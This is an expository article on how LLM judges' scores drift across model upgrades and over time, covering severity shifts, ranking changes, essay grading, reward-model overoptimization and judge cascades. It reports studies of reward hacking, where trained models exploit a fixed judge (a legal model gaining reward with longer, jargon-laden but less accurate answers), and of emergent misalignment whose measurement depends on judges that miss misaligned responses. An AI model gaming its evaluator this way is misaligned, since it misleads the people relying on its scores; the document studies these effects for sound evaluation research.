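Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of *x* on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is a constant that affects every output equally, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score without reversing the order of two totals.

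Suppose an old judge gave four research proposals scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows how those scores might change with a new judge.

| What changed | New scores | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin ($b_v$) | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Subtract 1 from the new scores |
| Order ($w_v$) | 5, 3, 8, 7 | Rescore the old proposals with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution ($g_v$) | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Not use the new judge for this task |

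The old average was 5, and the new averages are 6, 5.75 and 7. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude in every case that the new judge was more lenient.

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the rankings, but it can change which outputs pass a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 5, two of the four proposals pass under the old judge and three pass under the new one.

A change in how the judge ranks outputs is harder to correct. Suppose the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.8 and novelty 0.2, and the new judge swaps these weights. Proposal A has 8 for soundness and 3 for novelty, and proposal B has 7 for both. The old judge gives each proposal an overall score of 7. The new judge gives A 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, or 4, and still gives B 7. A rule that converts old overall scores into new ones can't reproduce this difference, because it would convert both 7s to the same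 number.

### Three upgrades of open judges

Zhang and Yang measured these changes in three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 (both 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 and 4 (27 and 31 billion), and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 (both 24 billion). Every judge scored the same research proposals, taken from machine learning papers that human reviewers had already assessed. The main results cover 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. They fixed their main analyses in advance, partly to test a common belief that newer judges are harsher.

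Changes in severity are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by comparing the order of every pair of proposals. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of 0.61 would mean that the judges agreed on the order of about 80% of pairs. A judge's ranking can change on a rerun, so the table also gives tau between two runs of each version.

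| Upgrade | Average change | Tau, old against new | Tau, same version run twice (old; new) | Pairs tied by the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 | 86% |

Two of the three judges became more lenient, and Gemma's average change was too small to distinguish from zero, so the belief about harsher judges was wrong here.

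Qwen's upgrade came closest to shifting all scores by the same amount. The new version gave higher scores to weak, middling and strong proposals, by roughly half a point on average. The upgrade replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but most of that was ordinary variation between runs, since rerunning the old version replaced 24% and rerunning the new one replaced 29%.

Gemma's average score changed little because the new version was stricter with some proposals and more lenient with others. It was 0.80 SD stricter with the third that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient with the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient with the top third. The order of the proposals changed too, since Gemma's two versions agreed on it much less often than either version agreed with itself. A wider spread of scores could explain the differences between the thirds, but not this reordering.

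The new order was probably better, because Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A user who wants the most accurate grades for new proposals has good reason to switch to Gemma 4, but would be wrong to compare its scores with last year's Gemma 3 scores.

Gemma 4 gave relatively high scores to longer proposals, which might suggest a length bias. Zhang and Yang took the 24 proposals with the most unusual changes in score, had another model shorten them by about 30% without removing any technical claims, and scored them again. The gap between the two versions of the judge stayed about the same. Removing hedging and rhetorical emphasis didn't change it either. The new preferences therefore seem to concern the content of the proposals, but the experiment doesn't identify which content.

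### A judge that gave almost everything the same score

Mistral Small 3.2 showed the clearest loss of resolution, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations did not reveal the problem. Each one discussed the particular proposal, and they shared little wording. None of the outputs that Zhang and Yang checked had a formatting error.

The new judge could also still find defects. When the researchers asked it to list them without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for proposals chosen as flawed and 8.0 for proposals chosen as sound. The old judge had listed slightly more for the sound ones. The new judge therefore seems to have lost the ability to turn its assessment into a score, and a user who checked only its explanations would probably have trusted it.

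Part of the problem was the wording of the prompt. On a smaller set of 48 proposals, Mistral 3.2 gave 90% the same score, whatever the temperature setting. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered this to 65% and raised the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the old version's 0.94. The task also mattered. When the two versions reviewed 48 short Python programs, half of them with a bug, the new one was 0.79 SD more lenient but separated good code from bad almost as well as the old one. Qwen's severity had changed on proposals but barely changed on code. A user therefore can't assume that an upgrade found safe for one task is safe for another.

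The finding that the Mistral upgrade replaced 59% of the top 30% needs some caution, because 86% of pairs were tied and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule therefore determined most of the selection. Another analysis in the same paper implies a figure of about 34%, and rerunning the old version replaced 38% of its own top 30%. The new judge's repetition of a single score is much stronger evidence that it had failed.

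### Open weights and closed models

All six of these judges have open weights, so users could keep the old versions. Upgrading an open-weight judge can still do harm, even when the version number barely changes. The Mistral upgrade, for example, was a minor revision of a model of the same size.

Closed judges change in similar ways. Zhang and Yang also compared dated snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 220 proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter, and with a pass mark of 6 the two reached different verdicts on 33% of the proposals. On the smaller set, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the less capable V4 Flash. Knowing that a replacement judge is newer or more capable therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will be stricter or more lenient.

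Switching to another model family was usually more disruptive than upgrading within one. Across the twelve possible switches between the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, severity changed by up to 1.6 SD, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% was different. Users of closed judges may have to make such a switch if their provider offers no suitable successor.

### Why the same facts did not close the gap

Two versions of a judge might give different scores because one has more background information than the other. The new Qwen, for example, could name the original paper for 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one. If this difference explained the gap in scores, giving both versions the same information should narrow the gap.

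Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma. A separate model extracted about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as which datasets it would use, and both versions received the same list. As a control, the researchers also tried lists of general statements about the research area, such as a definition of reinforcement learning. These lists contained no information about the proposal.

| Gap between old and new version | No list | Facts about the proposal | General statements |
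|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

The real facts closed little of the gap, and the uninformative statements closed at least as much. Adding a list apparently changes how the judges score, whatever the list contains.

This rules out a lack of basic facts as the main cause, but it does not rule out every difference in knowledge. The lists covered only about 5% of the problems the human reviewers had identified, so they contained little that should have decided a score. The researchers also tried lists of defects, which covered 29% of those problems. These seemed to narrow Qwen's gap, but a pre-planned test on Mistral found no such effect. Nobody has tried supplying evidence written by experts.

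The remaining gap could arise because the two versions assess an output differently, or because they make the same assessment but score it differently. To find out which, Zhang and Yang had another model compare the old and new explanations wherever a score had moved by at least a point. For Qwen, 46% of the paired explanations made essentially the same assessment but ended in a different score. The share was 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other pairs, the new explanation listed different defects. The formula at the start of this section is therefore probably too simple, because it assumes that both versions assess the criteria identically and differ only in how they combine them. The percentages are uncertain because no person checked the model's comparisons.

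### Whether the newer judge is more accurate

Newer models have often graded better over several years, which is part of the case for general judges, but a single upgrade can make a judge worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). They used a task from search engine research in which the judge grades a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3, and people have already graded the same passages.

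The researchers kept two prompts fixed. One asks the judge for a grade directly. The other asks it to rate how well the passage answers each of several questions related to the query, and the grade is calculated from those ratings. The table shows how often the judge's grade exactly matched the human grade on the 2019 test set.

| Upgrade | Direct grade | Grade from questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
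| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

Switching to GPT-5 mini made the judge much worse with one prompt and better with the other. Small open models were just as unpredictable. With the question-based prompt, Qwen3 8B agreed with people less than a third as often as its predecessor did, and the next version did better than both. Yang and colleagues likewise found no robust gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases. Rewriting a prompt for the new model might recover some of the losses, but the user would then have changed both the model and the prompt at once.

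Yu and colleagues also counted the cases that the old judge graded correctly and the new one got wrong. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini with the direct prompt, they report these cases as 28.0% of the old judge's correct grades. That can't be right, because exact agreement fell from about 58% to 37% over the two test sets, a loss of more than a third of the correct grades. The 28.0% fits if it is a share of all grades, in which case GPT-5 mini got nearly half of GPT-4o mini's correct cases wrong. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 2.3%, so some upgrades preserve most of the earlier verdicts.

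Some of the errors resemble Mistral's. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnose cases that an earlier model had graded correctly and a newer Gemini Flash model graded incorrectly. With the question-based prompt, it classified 18.3% of them as sound reasoning followed by a contradictory grade. The researchers checked 50 diagnoses by hand and agreed with them, although a Gemini model may not be the best judge of other Gemini models' mistakes.

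### Essay grades across five version changes

Changes in severity matter most when a score has direct consequences for someone. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national ENEM exam three times each. Each essay is scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five skills. Eleven of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays.

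The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and the table compares them on the Brazilian essays. Weighted kappa and the correlation both compare the judge's scores with human scores. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change | Severity | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
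| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points stricter | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points stricter | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. Severity rose in some cases and fell in others, even within the Claude Sonnet series. Sonnet 4.6 correlated with the human scores slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it took off another 133 points. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average would fall sharply even if its students wrote as well as before.

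Such a difference can cause many wrong decisions when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher on average than Nova Lite, so replacing one with the other would change many students' results.

Sunkavalli expected to find "silent drift", a change in a judge's severity that leaves its agreement with people the same, but found evidence against it. Users who monitor only agreement would miss such a change. The term does not refer here to a company changing a model without telling anyone. A change in severity counted as silent only if weighted kappa stayed within 0.02 of its old value, and none of the five pairs met this test. Weighted kappa clearly moved in four of them, and the result for the fifth, Llama, was inconclusive.

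Weighted kappa penalises the distance between two scores, so some of its movement reflects the change in severity. The correlations hardly moved, but this is only partly reassuring, because someone who monitored only the correlations would have missed a shift of 133 points. The study does not measure how often companies make unannounced changes.

After Sonnet 4 had graded all the Portuguese essays, its provider classified it as a legacy model and began refusing requests from Sunkavalli's account. The English essays had to be graded without it.

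Replacing a judge with one from another company could have an even larger effect. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The two were 219 points apart even though their scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for two trained people.

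All 12 judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so the study can't separate changes in the models from changes in how Amazon served them. The order of the judges by severity was also less stable in English, where rewording the grading instructions changed it considerably.

### The same responses, 9.85% or 0.50% misaligned

Safety researchers face this problem when they study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated topics. They usually measure the share of responses that count as misaligned. A judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and a response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

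The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes an attempt to reproduce a published result. Researchers had fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and reported that about 21.5% of its responses to broader questions were misaligned. The post's author generated 400 new responses from the same model but could no longer use the original judge, an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. A November 2024 snapshot gave a misalignment rate of 9.85%. Both the responses and the judge had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the judge alone.

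The author then had two open models score the same responses.

| Judge | Responses counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

Here the responses were identical, so the differences come from the judges. A researcher who used only Llama might conclude that the bad financial advice had hardly affected the model's other behaviour. To check the judges, the author labelled 100 responses by hand, mostly cases where the judges disagreed or the scores were near a cut-off. By these labels, GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a response as misaligned, but it missed some misaligned responses. GPT-OSS missed more, and Llama was "almost unusably conservative". One person's labels for difficult cases can't establish the true rate of misalignment, but they suggest that Llama missed nearly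 all the misaligned responses.

Llama was the best choice for reproducibility, because anyone can download the same weights and check the 0.50%, whereas the author could not access the original GPT-4o snapshot. Advocates of small judges recommend this kind of model, and its scores would have been stable but misleading. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar problem in a direct test, in which Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each rated 300 answers three times. Their ratings barely changed between runs, but the correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34, and both models tended to score too high.

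A rate alone doesn't show why Llama was so lenient. It might have ranked the responses sensibly but scored them all too high, in which case a higher cut-off would catch many of the bad ones. Or it might have been unable to tell bad responses from good ones. The published counts fit both explanations, so the author recommends reporting results across a range of cut-offs.

Even with one judge, the cut-off can matter a great deal, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Position*. When GPT-4o mini scored the responses of a model fine-tuned on legal data, 26.87% counted as misaligned if the alignment score had to be below 30, and 42.00% if a score of exactly 30 also counted. Judges tend to give round scores, and about 15% of the responses scored exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, gave 32.71% with either cut-off. But OpenAI's API doesn't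 provide those probabilities for GPT-5 mini, so a user who upgraded to it couldn't use this method.

Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same responses with GPT-5 mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini. The misalignment rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02% for one fine-tuned model and from 3.15% to 5.18% for another. A reader who compared rates from before and after the upgrade could wrongly think that the first model had become twice as dangerous.

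Strong judges can agree much more closely than this. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested which changes to the training data reduce misalignment in models trained partly on bad medical advice. Three judges scored the models' responses: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that the blog post's author could not access on Azure. GPT-4o's and Luna's alignment scores had a correlation of 0.95, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.90. Of the ten comparisons that all three judges scored, eight led to the same conclusion whichever judge was used. For example, by all three judges' scores, correcting a quarter of the bad answers reduced misalignment more than deleting them.

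Comparing models scored by the same judge is therefore safer than comparing rates from different studies. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini and the open Llama-3.1-70B as judges. It calculates how much fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour according to each judge, then averages the two changes instead of the raw scores. This reduces the effect of a judge that is always too strict or too lenient.

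It can't help if the judge rarely detects the behaviour. Suppose a new training method halves the true rate of misalignment. GPT-4o's count in the blog post's experiment might fall from 39 to about 20, which would be good evidence of an improvement, but Llama's would fall from 2 to 1, which would be weak evidence.

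## Why an unchanged judge can become less accurate

Keeping the old judge avoids the shifts that come with a new one, and its verdicts can stay reliable for years. They can still become less valid, because validity also depends on the outputs it grades and on what people now consider a good answer.

Published error rates seldom show this decline. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic verifiers, notes that almost every error rate it reports comes from a fixed set of outputs. Once a judge is in use, new models make new kinds of error, users' standards may rise, and developers choose whatever the judge scores highly.

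### Grading the answers of newer models

Singh and colleagues tested how well fine-tuned judges cope with newer models. They treat each input to a judge as a question from one distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ and two answers from another distribution $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

This lets them change the answers while keeping the questions the same, or the reverse.

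Most of the results concern DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models attempted each problem 20 times. The four weak models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, while the five strong models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. The strong models were mostly newer, so they represent the models whose answers a judge would grade after its training.

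Each test pair had a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't use differences in style between models to tell which was correct. The weak and strong sets used the same questions. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on judgements written by GPT-4o, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or both. A verdict counted as accurate only if the judge chose the correct answer with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

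| Base model | Training | Old judge, weak answers | Old judge, strong answers | New judge, strong answers | New judge, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
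| Ministral 8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Here, an "old" judge is one trained on weak models' answers, and a "new" judge is one trained on strong models' answers. Every old judge did worse on the strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Neither model size nor training method predicted the drop, and the 24-billion-parameter model had both the smallest drop and the largest.

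Outdated training doesn't explain all of this, because the strong models' answers seem to be harder to judge whatever the judge has learned from. Before any fine-tuning, the three base models already did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on those answers. Their average loss was 3.5 points, almost the same as the old judges' 3.6.

The effect of outdated training is clearer when an old and a new judge grade the same strong answers. The new judges scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher, or 4.1 on average. Judges trained with SFT alone gained at most 2 points, and those whose training included DPO gained at least 4. On weak answers, the new judges scored 1.1 points lower on average, with changes from −3.3 to +2.1, so the newer training data wasn't better overall.

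### Updating the judge and changing the questions

Instead of training a new judge, a developer can train the old one a little further on recent answers. When Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, the updated Llama, Ministral and Mistral judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points over the old ones on strong answers, while judges trained from scratch gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. These raw scores contradict the researchers' conclusion that updating largely removed the advantage of retraining from scratch. The updated judges went through the new answers only once and the others three times, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

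Judges were also less accurate on questions missing from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on. The gap appeared in 17 of 18 comparisons and reached 10.2 points. The base models' accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two sets, so the training must have caused most of the gap. The judges may have memorised solutions to their training problems. If so, a judge could look accurate on a benchmark for years and then get worse when the benchmark's developers replace the questions.

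The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields that depend more on knowledge. The old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. All the questions in the study have checkable answers, the judges have 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the models they graded date from 2024 and early 2025. The results don't show how quickly a judge of essays or medical advice would become less accurate.

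### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Large general judges have the same problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o grade one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Most of the other judges showed the same pattern.

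When weak models produced wrong solutions, they often contradicted themselves or made other easy-to-spot errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o, the larger judge, filtered out errors little better than Qwen2.5-7B did.

A frozen judge can therefore report progress that hasn't happened. Suppose an old and a new model both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. If it rejects 68% of the old model's wrong answers and 17% of the new model's, the two pass rates are

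$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.32 = 0.70, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.83 = 0.90$$

The pass rate rises by 20 points even though the new model is no better. The rejection rates in this example come from the two models that Qwen2.5-72B graded. Those two differ greatly in ability, so moving up one generation of models would usually cause a smaller error.

### When people become stricter

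People might come to judge the same outputs differently over time. This is hard to detect, because when someone complains that a chatbot has got worse, it may really have got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated changes in people's judgments from changes in the chatbots using votes from Chatbot Arena, where users can vote that both answers are bad instead of picking the better one.

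The analysis covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that shouldn't have changed because they were dated snapshots or had open weights. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

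Keeping the models fixed doesn't rule out every other cause. Users might have asked harder questions, for example, or a company might have served the same weights with different instructions. The researchers tested these explanations by restricting the comparison.

| Other explanation | Votes compared | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 points |
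| Changes in how companies served the models | Models whose typical answer length stayed stable | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the website | Votes within periods between changes | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
| Different people voting | Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |

The rise persisted under every restriction. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter than earlier ones, even on their first recorded vote. This fits the idea that people's standards rise as they get used to better AI, whether or not they have used the Arena before.

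Some doubt remains because the data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. The data also don't include the text of the prompts, so the questions may have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more of an answer or just noticed more of its flaws.

Rankings were much steadier. In 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. (It had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.) A simple model in the paper helps to explain the difference. If a voter sees two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts nothing below a threshold *r*, the vote is "both are bad" when

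$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first answer, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. The second voter would still pick the first answer if forced to choose.

The study suggests which judge models will lose accuracy fastest, though it didn't test any. A reward model fitted to choices between two answers should stay fairly accurate as people become stricter, because which answer they prefer changes little. A pointwise judge that learned in 2023 which answers were acceptable would keep passing answers that people rejected in 2024. A reward model has the same weakness if its users set a pass mark and never revise it.

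Whether this is a fault depends on what the judge is used for. A frozen judge preserves the 2023 standard, which is needed to tell whether chatbots have improved since then, but predicting whether customers will be satisfied requires the current standard. Acceptability labels pooled from several years mix different standards, so they provide neither.

### What happens when developers optimise for a fixed judge

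A judge also becomes less accurate when developers use its scores to choose or train the models it grades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple account of the first stage. Suppose a judge's score *S* is an answer's true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The average quality of answers that score *s* is then

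$$E[X \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and the judge's error vary equally, luck accounts on average for half of a high score's distance above the mean. For example, if a team tries 20 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 2.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but the version's true quality will be only 1.3 above it. This happens even if nobody trains on the judge's scores or tries to fool it.

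Under this formula, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it eventually fell. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against each small model, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then declined.

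For the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. Quality peaks when *d* reaches α/2β, and any further selection makes the answers worse. The decline means that the judge's errors can't all be simple noise. Optimisation must also be finding answers that the judge systematically overrates.

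*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set of questions was 43 points lower than before training. The answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Larger judges and more training data delay the decline, but data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

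$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 22%. Someone who optimises beyond what the data supports risks making the answers worse.

Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show how well a judge will hold up when a model is trained on its verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train models to write stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes for stories, rated the results. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the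 model trained with the verdict-only judge wrote the higher-rated stories.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter writer trained with a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with the judge's original, untrained version had reached 542. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Larger judges generally led to higher ratings for the writer. Among verdict-only judges, going from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the writer's peak from 1,488 to 1,719 on a separate set of ratings. A test on fixed answers could miss this advantage of larger judges.

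The gold judge is itself a fixed model, so its ratings may not match human taste. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from the writer trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from verdict-only training in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the result.

### Whether the ageing can be measured

Supporters of frozen judges reply that they can measure how a frozen judge's accuracy declines and retrain it on a known date. If a judge keeps changing, they argue, a fall in scores could mean either worse outputs or a stricter judge.

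The reply is partly right, but a frozen judge's scores mix two effects as well. The average score is the average true quality *Q* plus the judge's average error *E*, so a change in the score is

$$\Delta \text{score} = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

Freezing the judge prevents only the changes in *E* that come from the judge. *E* can also change because the outputs change, as in the earlier comparison of 70% and 90% pass rates.

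Users of a changing judge can also, at least partly, tell changes in the judge from changes in the outputs. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly rescores an anchor set with fixed human labels. New outputs can't affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

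The same anchor set can't show whether a frozen judge has become less accurate, because the judge will always give the old outputs the same scores. Detecting a loss of accuracy requires new human labels.

| Outputs | Human labels | What a change in the judge's agreement with people reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The judge has changed |
| Old | New | People's standards have changed, if the judge is frozen |
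| New | New | New outputs, new standards or both have affected accuracy, if the judge is frozen |

New labels also allow a correction. In the earlier example, they would show that the judge accepts 95% of the new model's correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones. The true share of correct answers is then

$$\frac{0.902 - 0.83}{0.95 - 0.83} = 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 92% with the old model's 32% in place of 83%, so using last year's error rates would make the result badly wrong. Even with the right rates, dividing by 0.12 multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by about eight, so a judge this outdated is of little use even after correction.

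Measuring accuracy on new outputs can also make a sound judge look faulty. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied judges that check only one of two requirements. In one experiment, a mathematical answer had to be correct and appear in a box, and the judge checked only the box. They measured the judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure. For a perfect box checker,

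$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

where *q* is the share of failures that have a box but the wrong answer. As the model learned to use boxes, *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and even a perfect checker's AUC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to the 0.50 of random guessing, although it could still spot a missing box almost perfectly.

A developer who saw that figure might retrain the judge on recent outputs, which contain hardly any missing boxes. In a similar experiment on electrocardiograms, this kind of retraining made the judge worse at its own task. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing such a judge on the kind of failure it is supposed to catch.

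The reply is strongest on retraining. The owner of an open judge, large or small, chooses when to retrain it, keeps both versions and can score old and new outputs with each. Users of a closed judge can make that comparison only while the company offers both versions.

Retraining still replaces one judge with another, so the new judge has to rescore last year's outputs before anyone compares the two years. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics tests, rescoring older answers with the new judge would have lowered accuracy by about one point on average, while using the old judge on newer answers lowered it by four.

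## Using small and large judges together, and testing for drift

Users can combine judges in a cascade, where a cheap judge grades every item and passes only the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive judge. This can save most of the cost, but the scores depend on two judges, and either one can change. Users can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of outputs at intervals.

### How a cascade works

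The small judge gives each verdict with a confidence score, which should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right. If the score reaches the user's threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the item is escalated to the large judge, which grades it from scratch and replaces the first verdict with its own.

Suppose a user has 10,000 answers to grade, and the cheap judge costs $0.0001 per answer and the strong one $0.01. The cheap judge grades everything for $1. If a quarter of the answers fall below the threshold, the strong judge grades 2,500 of them for $25, so the total is $26. Using the strong judge for everything would cost $100. If the cheap judge is right on 95% of the answers it keeps, and the strong judge on 85% of the harder ones it receives, the overall accuracy is

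$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.85 = 92.5\%$$

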